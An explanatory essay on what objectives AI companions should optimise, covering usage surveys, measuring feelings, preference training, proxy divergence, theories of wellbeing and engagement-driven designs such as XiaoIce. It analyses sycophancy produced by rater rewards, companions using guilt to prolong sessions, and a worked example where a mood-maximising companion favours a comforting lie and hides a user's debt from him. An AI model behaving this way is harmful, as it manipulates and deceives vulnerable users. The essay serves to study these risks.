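# What should an AI companion optimise? Happiness, engagement and wellbeing as objectives

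## What it means to give a companion an emotional goal

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for company, emotional support or a personal relationship. Some firms sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer users a character to befriend, confide in or date. Other people use ChatGPT or another general-purpose assistant in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for chatbots that developers design to engage emotionally with users, often in an intimate social role. The wider sense is more useful here because the narrower one leaves out most of the use that surveys find.

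An affective objective is a training or product design goal stated in terms of the user's feelings, such as making the user happier, calmer or less lonely. Optimising for approval ratings or usage can also lead a companion to influence users' feelings without any such stated goal, because both measures depend partly on how people feel when they use it. Whether an objective is good depends on what the developer measures, over what period, and how strongly the system optimises for that measure.

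### How many people use AI this way

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults before a trial of warmer and colder models. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had gone to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% to AI designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have used AI this way, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely.

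US estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to more than half, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of adult internet users had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Within that group, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat.

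Narrower or smaller surveys give different figures. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports on a study of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of a George Mason University sample of 507 adults used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That last figure is so far from Pew's that it is best treated as an outlier.

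Both surveys found that few people use Character.AI. In the Elon sample, 8% had used it in the past six months, compared with 83% for ChatGPT, and Pew found that 3% of all adults use it. The goals developers set for ordinary assistants therefore affect more people in emotional conversations than the goals of dedicated companions, although Bengio and colleagues note that some dedicated products have tens of millions of active users.

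### Feelings and how to measure them

Two of these surveys also asked how the conversations affect people, and their results look hard to reconcile. In the Elon sample, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they feel worse. Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their happiness, and 16% said help, 9% said hurt, and 74% said neither. The samples differ, since Pew included people who use chatbots only for work or search. The questions also differ, since Elon asked about feelings after an interaction and Pew asked about happiness in general.

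Psychologists distinguish between emotion, mood and affect. An emotion is a short reaction to something in particular, such as anger at a remark. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. Affect covers both. It is how a person feels at a given time, and researchers usually describe it by valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Contentment and elation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, so the instruction "make the user feel good" is ambiguous.

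Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to more than feeling good. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for making wellbeing the objective of language models, treats it as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the long term. Its examples are a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and an athlete who suffers through a session but takes pride in a personal record. Conversely, someone may enjoy a cigarette but dislike the habit. People also get used to pleasant things, so a better mood today may have no effect a month later.

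The simplest way to learn how someone feels is to ask. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate how engaging and likeable the model was on scales from 0 to 100. They also asked participants weekly about sadness when conversations ended. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out one known fault of self-report: people from different cultures and groups read questions and response scales differently, so two people with equivalent experiences can report different numbers.

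It also matters when loneliness is measured. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas, who studies chatbots at Harvard Business School, describes finding that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. This happens every day for a week, but they do not start the next day less lonely than the first. A researcher who asked only at the end of each chat would therefore record a success every time, while one who asked only in the mornings would record no change.

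A developer can also infer feelings from text or voice, using software that assigns a likely emotion or a valence score to the user's words or to their pitch and pace. This interrupts nobody and works on millions of conversations, but it scores only the expression of a feeling. Irony, politeness and habitual understatement all cause errors, and someone who types "I'm fine" may not be. When a condition is rare, false positives can also distort estimates of how common it is. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about a million of its roughly 700 million weekly users. Yet a detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody were affected, so the estimate means little without the detector's error rate.

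Behaviour, such as messages sent, minutes spent and return visits, is the easiest thing to measure, but it is weak evidence of how people feel. Kirk and colleagues rely on a distinction between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can go on wanting something they like less and less, as gamblers sometimes do. A return visit is evidence of wanting. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) adds that time spent and frequency of use may indicate a successful product while hiding the loss of time with other people.

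All of these measures are proxies for what a developer cares about. Gabriel and colleagues observe that no tool measures pleasure directly, let alone wellbeing, and that researchers often have to trade construct validity (how closely a measure relates to the unobservable thing) against ease of measurement. They also warn that most wellbeing measures rest on correlations. Even if contented users write longer messages, a companion won't make people content by getting them to write longer ones.

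### Where an objective enters a system

A developer can build an objective into a companion through the training reward, product metrics and tests, written instructions, and limits it may not cross.

The reward is the number that training tries to increase. It shapes the model itself, and so affects every later conversation.

Product metrics work more slowly. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its product and keeps the version with the better results. Anderson and colleagues argue that nearly all such testing centres on engagement (how much and how often people use a product) or similar measures for individual users, and that retention targets and usage-based pricing push companies in the same direction. Even if a company never trains its model on retention, repeated testing may leave it with the versions that retained people best.

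Developers place written instructions before the conversation to set the companion's character, tone and aims. Some users add their own. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat and respond to them, and 16% had customised its personality.

Unlike a limit, a reward allows trade-offs. Suppose a developer subtracts a few points whenever a companion discourages a user from seeing friends. If this discouragement leads to longer sessions, and those earn more points than the penalty removes, training will still favour it. A limit rules out the behaviour whatever the score, but developers may not be able to enforce it fully. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no combination of current safeguards is perfectly reliable.

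These settings can conflict. A company may instruct its companion to encourage friendships while using A/B tests to choose the versions that keep users in the app longest. De Freitas qualifies his own loneliness result in a similar way. He tested the technology's raw capability, but in practice people use it through an app whose maker may have other incentives.

### Training on human preferences

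Most large developers base at least part of the reward on people's choices between replies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text.
2. The model produces two or more replies to the same message, and a human rater marks the better one.
3. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns each reply a score *r*. The usual formula makes the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B equal to 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
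4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The smaller the penalty, the harder the optimisation.

No training step specifies an emotion. Feelings affect training through the rater, who judges a single exchange immediately and may not be the user who will live with the advice. Anderson and colleagues think this works well when success is immediately visible, as with working code or a clear explanation. But they argue that in personal matters raters tend to reward affirmation, and training then blurs the difference between supporting a person and endorsing their beliefs. The result is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that pleases the user but lacks adequate grounds.

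Asking raters to judge long-term benefits instead would not solve the problem, because raters cannot see those benefits. Less regret, a repaired friendship or steadier habits appear weeks later, if at all, and a developer who did observe them would struggle to tell which of several hundred replies had helped. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training needs a signal for every reply, so developers fall back on plentiful signals, which cover only one turn or one session.

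### Four candidate objectives

Suppose a man writes to his companion at midnight that he has quarrelled with his sister and never wants to speak to her again. If the companion is optimising a single emotional state, such as happiness, its best reply may be a joke or a change of subject. A companion optimising for his approval would tend to tell him that his sister behaved badly, and one optimising for engagement would tend to ask a series of questions that invite long answers. A companion that considers his wellbeing more broadly might ask what happened, mention that his sister may see it differently, and suggest that he sleep before he decides anything.

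The wider objective is also the vaguest of the four. Anderson and colleagues list reduced regret, progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs among the outcomes it could include. Someone has to decide how much each of these matters compared with the others and with what the man says he wants. Gabriel and colleagues call how to balance short-term wishes and long-term wellbeing one of the most important open questions in the design of assistants.

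Often one reply would do well on all four measures. A warm, attentive answer can cheer him up, win a good rating, bring him back tomorrow and help him with his sister. A simple measure can therefore look harmless in early testing, before anyone has optimised hard for it.

### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

Suppose a developer wants users to be less lonely next month but can measure only the rating they give at the end of a chat. Let T be the real benefit of a reply. The rating P is then T + E, where E is the effect of everything that changes the rating without helping the user, such as flattery, novelty or siding with the user against an absent friend. Assume for simplicity that T and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. The expected benefit of a reply with rating P is then P/2. If the developer selects replies that score 2, the expected benefit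 is 1 and E is expected to account for the other point. If the developer selects replies that score 6, the expected benefit is 3 and E is expected to account for the other 3 points. The user is still expected to benefit, but the expected gap between the rating and the benefit has tripled.

The problem gets worse once the easy improvements run out. Further training may then produce replies that raise E but lower T, for example by agreeing that the friend is not worth the trouble. If it does, ratings will rise while users become lonelier.

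Real systems are messier than this, but the difficulty is general. Bengio and colleagues count among the basic gaps in the science of AI the fact that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. Kirk and colleagues found a case of this in their trials of relationship-seeking models, which show personality, claim feelings, disclose things about themselves and signal interest in a bond. People's first impressions overstated how engaging they would find such a model after a month. Gabriel and colleagues propose, as a partial remedy, using many proxies at once, checking how they behave in practice and avoiding too close a fit to any one of them.

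A companion can also raise its score by changing the user, without improving its replies. For example, a user who has come to expect constant agreement will rate it highly. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants may shape people's future preferences, and that in a deep relationship it may become hard to tell whether the system has improved someone's wellbeing or the person has adapted to the system.

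### Manipulation, dependence and disclosure

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. A companion that answers "goodnight" with a reproach about being left alone exploits guilt. One that answers "you said you start work at eight, shall we stop?" gives the user a reason they can accept or reject. Both replies act on feelings, as does any consolation, so emotional influence alone doesn't make a reply manipulative. Manipulation can also arise without anyone at the company planning it, because training can favour the reproach if people who received it stayed longer.

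Emotional dependence is a felt need for the companion that persists when the companion no longer helps, or that displaces other support. Bengio and colleagues define it more clinically, as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Attachment alone meets neither definition. In the Elon survey, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, but that alone does not show dependence, since people also miss things that are useful to them.

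Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, takes De Freitas's loneliness result as a sign of addictive technology, because relief that is gone by morning sends the person back for more. De Freitas considers the same result worth celebrating, partly because the loneliest people benefited most. The result alone fits both readings, since the relief a meal brings is also gone by the next day. Evidence that people return for less and less benefit, or drop other company to return, would support Epstein's reading.

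Telling users that they are talking to an AI is an obvious safeguard against manipulation, but it may only partly work. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reports in the same discussion that people value identical responses less when they believe ChatGPT wrote them. A message they value less can still move them, though. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the long record of people attributing minds to machines, including the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users saw understanding in superficial cues. They conclude that knowing they are talking to a computational system may not be enough to stop people from responding as if it had a human-like mind. In the Elon survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing. One respondent, who was sure that it does not, added that "it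 is good at making me feel like it does".

A company can also disclose the wrong fact. A user who is notified that the companion is an AI still doesn't know why it has just asked for five more minutes. If the company explained that it chose the request because it lengthened sessions in an A/B test, some users would discount the request and leave. Others, lonely or in distress, would understand the explanation but stay anyway, and the request would still be exploiting their vulnerability.

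## A companion that maximises happiness: the ethical argument

Suppose a developer could measure a user's feelings without error and trained a companion only to improve them. Most of the problems with proxies would disappear, because the score would measure exactly what the developer wanted to improve. It would still be an open question whether a companion should maximise how good its user feels.

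Happiness here means the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* mentions a wider but uncommon sense, in which a life counts as happy because it was full of good things, even if the person was usually miserable. A developer who adopted that sense would be proposing something different.

### The case for happiness as the only goal

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that wellbeing matters on every plausible ethical view. Happiness has a place in all the main accounts of wellbeing. Some philosophers think wellbeing consists only of happiness. Others think it consists of getting what you want, and nearly everyone wants to be happy. Others list several things that are good for people, and they usually include happiness. A developer who makes users happier therefore does them some good whichever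 account is right.

Relieving misery is also urgent. Someone having a panic attack needs it to stop, and nobody has to settle what a good life is before helping. A developer can give suffering extra weight in the target to reflect this urgency. If a point of happiness gained below zero counts three times as much as one gained above it, lifting one user from −5 to 0 is worth 15, while lifting another from 5 to 10 is worth 5.

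A single target is easier to check than a list. Suppose a company claims that its companion promotes happiness, friendship, knowledge and independence. If users become less happy, the company can point to what they have learned, and unless it has fixed the weights in advance, it can excuse any result this way. If the only target were a happiness score, an outside auditor could run a trial and report whether the score rose. A list also invites paternalism, because someone at the company must decide what is good for people who may not want it.

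These arguments support happiness as a goal better than they support it as the only goal. A companion trained to maximise one number will give up any amount of anything else for a small gain in that number. Making happiness the only goal is therefore justified only if nothing else matters, which is a much stronger claim than that happiness matters. The urgency of misery supports a companion that relieves severe distress, but that could be one aim among several. Being easy to check is an advantage of any single number, including minutes of use. A company that decides only feelings count is also being paternalistic, because it makes that decision for all its users, including those who would rather know the truth about their marriage than feel good about it.

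### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. The division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it but still calls it standard.

Suppose a woman tells her companion every evening about the novel she is writing. Twelve publishers have rejected it, mainly because the dialogue is wooden. She asks the companion whether the book is any good.

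Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they would want the companion to give the writer the answer that leads to the best balance over her whole life. Praise would please her tonight, but if it leads to another five years of rejections, criticism might be better for her. So even a hedonist has reason to object to a companion that maximises mood at the end of each session. But if she writes only for pleasure and will never submit the book again, a hedonist would not think false praise was bad for her.

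In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an odd result of this view with a choice between a full human life of eighty years and the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure for as long as you like. If the human life has an average intensity of 10 and the oyster's has 0.01 (both figures are invented), the human life is worth 80 × 10 = 800, and the oyster's is worth more after 80,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. A companion that kept someone mildly amused for decades would raise the same worry.

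John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell which are better. Critics answer that if nobility makes a pleasure better, then nobility is good in itself and pleasure is not the only good. A developer who followed Mill would also need someone to grade users' pleasures, a judgement that having a single target was meant to avoid.

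Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists favoured this approach partly because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices reveal preferences. Product teams reason similarly when they treat a return visit as evidence that the user benefited. The novelist wants to write a good book, not just to believe she has written one. False praise doesn't fulfil that desire, however pleased she feels, so a companion built on this theory would tell her about the dialogue.

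The implications of a desire theory of wellbeing depend on which desires count. If only present desires count, the theory seems to imply that an angry boy who holds a gun to his own head to punish his mother for keeping him out of a nightclub would be better off pulling the trigger. If every desire over a lifetime counts equally, the theory faces a problem raised by Parfit, who imagines a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving each morning. Each dose fulfils a strong desire, so taking up the drug would seem to improve one's life. By the same reasoning, a companion that taught a user to crave a nightly message, and then sent it, would seem to improve the user's life by fulfilling 365 strong desires a year.

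One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to need a chatbot to sleep. But people can form those desires in ignorance. A young man raised in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he doesn't know what life as a cook or gardener would be like, and a teenager whose only confidant has been an AI companion may prefer it to friendships he has never had. Many desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Even this doesn't resolve John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be best for her. Others think the example shows that we want things because we take them to be good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good.

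Objective-list theories hold that some things, commonly including knowledge, friendship and achievement, benefit people for reasons other than pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. A companion built on such a list would tell the novelist the truth and might suggest a writers' group, where she could improve and make friends, even if the idea did not appeal to her. Critics usually object that these theories are elitist. Some theorists respond by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it, and others put autonomy on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on them. A developer could believe that knowledge benefits users and still have the companion answer only what they ask.

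In practice, kind and specific criticism might well be the best answer to the novelist on all three theories. The theories differ most clearly when a false belief is pleasant and the person who holds it will never find out that it is false.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, you would plug in for life. You could have the experience of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and you would not remember having plugged in. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay out to help them. If only feelings matter to how well your life goes, you should plug in.

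Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers, a philosopher, tested the 1974 version on students and found that 84% refused, while Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% refused a shorter version. Nozick thought people refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, as well as have the experience of it. The refusals alone do not prove him right, since most people also want money, which is not good in itself. The argument has to be that contact with reality really is good for people, and that this best explains why it matters to so many of them.

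Critics have therefore looked for other explanations, such as status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed reversing the question by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and may leave. When Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version in 2010, far fewer people chose reality, although his sample was small. Weijers then asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and 55% of respondents thought she should choose the machine.

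Others refuse because they do not accept the premises of the story. In Weijers's study, 34% of those who stayed out ignored some stipulation, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr found failures of imagination among 46% of philosophers who chose reality and 39% of laypeople. Some people also mention responsibilities to others, which are a moral reason for staying out but do not affect whether the machine would be good for them.

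The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists do best to grant that the intuition that reality matters is strong, and to explain it away. People tend to find pleasure when they are absorbed in something else, which is known as the paradox of hedonism. Those who value real achievement for its own sake may therefore end up with more pleasure than those who pursue pleasure directly. Their belief that reality matters would then be useful, whether or not it was true.

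Hedonism's opponents have redesigned the thought experiment in response. They compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one spent in a machine. Shelly Kagan's version has no machine. A businessman is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. To a hedonist, his life is as good for him as one in which the love is real. Most people find that hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the choice is too easy when the two lives feel the same. Anyone less than certain that hedonism is true should prefer the real life, because it has just as much pleasure and might be better, so the preference is weak evidence of how much reality is worth.

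The machine is also a problem for theories other than hedonism. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, doubts the usual view that it poses no problem for desire theories. For example, some people want to plug in, and on a simple desire theory doing so would be good for them. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, calls the objection a distraction, partly because it is hard to see why being in the real world should matter.

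The surveys greatly weaken the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism, but they do not show that hedonism is true. Even in Weijers's version about the stranger, close to half of respondents chose reality over greater pleasure. A developer whose companion deceives people for their own happiness is choosing pleasure over reality for every user. The developer also cannot easily ask someone whether they want a particular comforting lie without revealing that it is a lie.

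The comparison of two equally pleasant lives suggests a modest design rule, even if it proves little about value. If a true reply and a false one would leave the user feeling equally good, the companion should give the true one. The rule doesn't settle what the companion should do when the true reply would make the user feel worse than the false one.

### Attachment to a machine

Kagan's businessman is wrong about who loves him, and a user who thinks her companion loves her seems to make the same mistake. In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, Weber-Guskar (2021) asks whether affectionate relationships with such systems are wrong in themselves. Her examples are a woman with a robot dinosaur called Pleo, a man who lives with a hologram called Azuma, and a New Yorker who confided in Replika during the 2020 lockdown. All three are healthy adults who also have human relationships.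 She sets aside cases where users are dependent or companies misuse the attachment.

One argument against relationships with AI companions is that affection requires believing that the other side has feelings, so the user must be deceived or self-deceived. Weber-Guskar replies that the man may only imagine Azuma's feelings, much as readers are moved by Anna Karenina without believing she is real. She concedes that this is harder to sustain with something that answers back and shares one's daily routine for years. She also suggests, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a person could treat a system as having beliefs and emotions because doing so predicts its behaviour well, without deciding what goes on inside it. Finally, she doubts that self-deception is as bad as deceiving someone else.

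A different argument is that good relationships need feeling on both sides. Weber-Guskar rejects this as a general rule because parents love infants who cannot return comparable emotions, and people grow fond of parakeets. But she accepts that a machine cannot provide some things people value in each other, such as understanding that comes from having felt something similar, or the knowledge that the other person is free to leave and has stayed.

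Weber-Guskar also considers whether such attachments lead people to neglect others. Someone might save their robot from an oncoming car instead of a child, but she thinks this would be a failure of motivation, and that the attachment gives no good reason to rank a machine above a child. Another objection is that time and affection are limited and machines do not need them. She replies that nobody has a right to another person's love, so a user who gives affection to a machine wrongs no one.

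Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, go further and argue that real friendship with an AI is already possible. On their account, what matters in a friendship is that both sides mean well and most of their interactions are rewarding, and feelings are a proxy for this. A reserved friend may want your success more than an excitable one does, yet feel less joy when you succeed.

These are reasons not to condemn attachment as such, but they give little support to a companion that maximises happiness. Weber-Guskar assumes that nobody has misled the three users about what they bought. If a companion's claims of love cheered people up, training it to improve mood would favour those claims whether or not users believed them. Her assumption would not hold for users who did believe them. A system trained only to lift someone's mood might make every conversation rewarding, but it is doubtful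 whether that amounts to meaning well, as Weijers and Munn's standard requires.

### Feelings that fit the facts

Weber-Guskar uses an account of emotion in which each type of emotion has a target and a formal object. The target is whatever the emotion is about, and the formal object is the property the target must have for the emotion to be appropriate. The formal object of fear is danger, so fear of a wild animal is appropriate if the animal is dangerous. By the same reasoning, if a companion has no feelings, a user can appropriately enjoy its compliments but cannot appropriately be glad that it is happy.

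The account extends naturally to the unpleasant emotions that people bring to a companion.

| Emotion | It fits when | What it can prompt | A reply that only lifts the mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | there is danger | escape or preparation | telling a woman whose former partner is following her that it is probably nothing |
| Guilt | the person has done wrong | apology and repair | telling a man who lied to his brother that everyone does it |
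| Anger | someone has wronged them | a protest or a refusal | distracting an employee whose manager has kept her wages |
| Grief | they have lost someone or something they valued | remembering, and turning to others who share the loss | steering a widower away from the subject of his wife |

Whether an emotion fits the facts is a separate question from whether it is useful. Fear before an exam may fit the situation and still make a student do worse. Grief can fit a loss long after it has stopped helping anyone.

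A companion can relieve guilt by helping someone make amends, by correcting their mistaken belief that they are to blame, or by talking them out of guilt that is warranted. Imagine a woman who blames herself for her father's cancer and a man who drove home drunk and hit a parked car. The companion tells each of them "You did nothing wrong", which is true only of the woman. If their happiness rises by the same amount, a companion trained to maximise happiness earns the same reward for both replies.

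A companion can still help people out of misery. Distress doesn't always fit the situation. People often panic when they are in no danger, and some blame themselves for harm that others did to them. An emotion that fits can also be far too strong. The fit is some reason not to talk a person out of it, but their need for sleep may matter more.

People also sometimes want unpleasant feelings because they are useful. Maya Tamir, a psychologist at the Hebrew University, and two colleagues tested this in 2008. Participants who expected a confrontational task preferred activities that would make them angrier, while those who expected a peaceful task did not. Anger improved performance only on the confrontational task. These were laboratory tasks, but the preference is familiar from everyday life. For example, someone about to ask a landlord for a withheld deposit may not want to calm down first.

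A hedonist can accept most of this. Useful fear and anger prevent later suffering, so a companion that maximised happiness over a whole life would leave them alone. The remaining disagreement is over feelings that fit the situation but do no good. Hindriks and Douven's work on the experience machine offers some evidence about these. They replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without altering what they perceive, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a choice between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. On that interpretation, people split almost evenly, so a developer cannot assume either that users want every fitting sorrow removed or that they want to keep it.

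### When people value happiness too much

The paradox of hedonism is partly an empirical claim, and psychologists have tested it. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) argued that people who prize happiness set a high standard for how they feel and are disappointed when they fall short. This disappointment makes them less happy, whereas disappointment over a grade doesn't lower the grade. Mauss and colleagues expected this mostly when things are going well, because people in bad circumstances can blame those for their unhappiness.

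Their first study surveyed 59 women in the Denver area who had recently been through a stressful event, such as a divorce or an injury. The women rated seven statements, including "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among women with less stress over the past 18 months, those who valued happiness more had a worse balance of moods, lower life satisfaction, lower psychological wellbeing and more symptoms of depression. The researchers found no such link among women with more stress.

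A survey like this cannot show whether valuing happiness or being unhappy came first. One of the seven statements was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", and unhappy people have an obvious reason to agree with that. Mauss and colleagues reply that reverse causation would not easily explain why the link appeared only at low stress.

Their second study was an experiment, and they analysed the results for 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article about the benefits of happiness, while others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each then watched a two-minute film clip, which was either sad or showed a figure skater happily winning. Those who had read about happiness reacted less positively to the happy clip, and disappointment with their own feelings statistically accounted for the difference. There was no such difference among those who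 watched the sad clip. This is better evidence of cause, but each of the four groups had only about 17 women, and in a pilot test the article had raised the value people placed on happiness only from 4.0 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

Later results are mixed. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, gave the same seven statements to 683 people in French-speaking Belgium. Those who valued happiness more had somewhat lower life satisfaction (a standardised coefficient of −0.15, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect negative one) and more symptoms of depression (0.27). *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of women in Spain, found the same pattern for only one of its three measures, negative feelings.

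Culture also seems to matter. Hansenne cites an earlier comparison in which valuing happiness went with lower wellbeing in an American sample (correlation −0.26) but higher wellbeing in Russia (0.31) and East Asia (0.25), with no significant link in Germany. Datu, Bernardo and Valdez (2021), in *The emotional rewards of valuing happiness*, surveyed Filipino adolescents three times and found that those who valued happiness more had more positive feelings later.

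The largest test is *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, which followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. People who generally valued happiness more also had higher well-being. When someone came to value it more than before, their life satisfaction was unchanged a year later, though their positive and negative feelings had both increased. These results do not support a general rule that valuing happiness backfires, and they carry more weight than two small studies of American women because they come from a large population sample.

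The narrower claim that how people pursue happiness matters has more support. Hansenne also asked whether people plan their days around activities they expect to enjoy. Those who did had higher life satisfaction (0.27) and fewer symptoms of depression (−0.17), although happier people may simply have more freedom to plan that way. In *The pressure to avoid negative emotions*, Dolan (2021) reports on research that linked valuing happiness to feeling pressure to avoid negative emotions, and linked that pressure to lower wellbeing.

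None of these studies involved a companion, and a companion can aim at a user's happiness without the user thinking about it. The design most at risk from the paradox would ask for a happiness rating after every chat and treat each low score as a fault to fix. A design that suggested a walk with a friend would be closer to what Hansenne's happier participants did. A developer who cared only about happiness would have reason to prefer the second design, so the paradox affects how a companion should pursue happiness but doesn't show that happiness is the wrong goal.

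### Twenty sessions with a problem

Several of the objections so far concern a short time horizon. The following example uses invented numbers to show which of the faults a longer horizon would fix.

A user has a problem with a severity of 20, such as a debt he has not told his wife about. His mood at the end of a session is 70, minus the problem's severity, plus the effect of the companion's reply.

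- Reassurance adds 10 to his mood, but the severity grows by 1 each session.
- Facing the problem costs him 5, but the severity falls by 2 each session until it reaches zero.
- If the companion convinces him that there is no problem, he feels none of its severity and his mood is 70 every time.

| Session | Reassurance: mood (total so far) | Facing the problem: mood (total so far) | Denial: mood (total so far) |
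|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 (60) | 45 (45) | 70 (70) |
| 6 | 55 (345) | 55 (300) | 70 (420) |
| 11 | 50 (605) | 65 (605) | 70 (770) |
| 20 | 41 (1,010) | 65 (1,190) | 70 (1,400) |

If we leave denial aside for now, a companion trained on one session at a time would choose reassurance, which scores 60 points against 45 for facing the problem. The two replies leave him in the same mood by session 6, but their totals are not equal until session 11, so a developer who counted ten sessions or fewer would still train the companion to reassure him. Over all 20 sessions, facing the problem scores 180 points more. Real values would have to come from clinical evidence on what reassurance does to particular problems, but if they were similar to these, counting more sessions would correct the neglect.

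A longer horizon would not prevent the deception, because denial is ahead from the first session onwards. Suppose facing the problem stopped lowering his mood once the problem had gone, so that his mood was 70 from session 11 onwards. The total over 20 sessions would be 1,240, which is 160 behind denial. Both replies would then score 70 in every session, so no horizon would close the gap. Under denial, meanwhile, the debt grows unseen, and its severity is 40 after 20 sessions.

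Denial can produce a lower total than facing the problem if the user later discovers the truth. Suppose he learns it after session 20 and spends the next 20 sessions facing a problem that is now twice as severe. His total over 40 sessions would be 2,280, against 2,490 if he had faced it from the start, even with the 5-point reduction lasting throughout. A longer horizon therefore penalises lies that the user discovers, but it also rewards a companion for preventing discovery, for instance by discouraging him from opening his post or talking to his wife.

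A developer could forbid a companion from making false statements, however much they would improve the user's mood. The happiness objective alone could not justify that rule, because by that objective a pleasant lie that nobody ever discovers does the user no harm.

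## Companions built to keep people talking

Microsoft and Chai Research have each published the engagement measure they pursued when building a companion. Microsoft's 2018 paper covers XiaoIce, a social chatbot it had launched in China, and Chai Research's 2023 paper covers its app, Chai. Both systems belong to an earlier generation of AI, but the papers explain step by step how a developer can turn the aim of keeping people talking into a measure that a machine can optimise.

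### XiaoIce and the length of a session

Microsoft released XiaoIce in May 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported more than 660 million subscribed users in five countries. They designed it mainly as a companion that people would form long-term emotional connections with. On WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, they gave it the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour.

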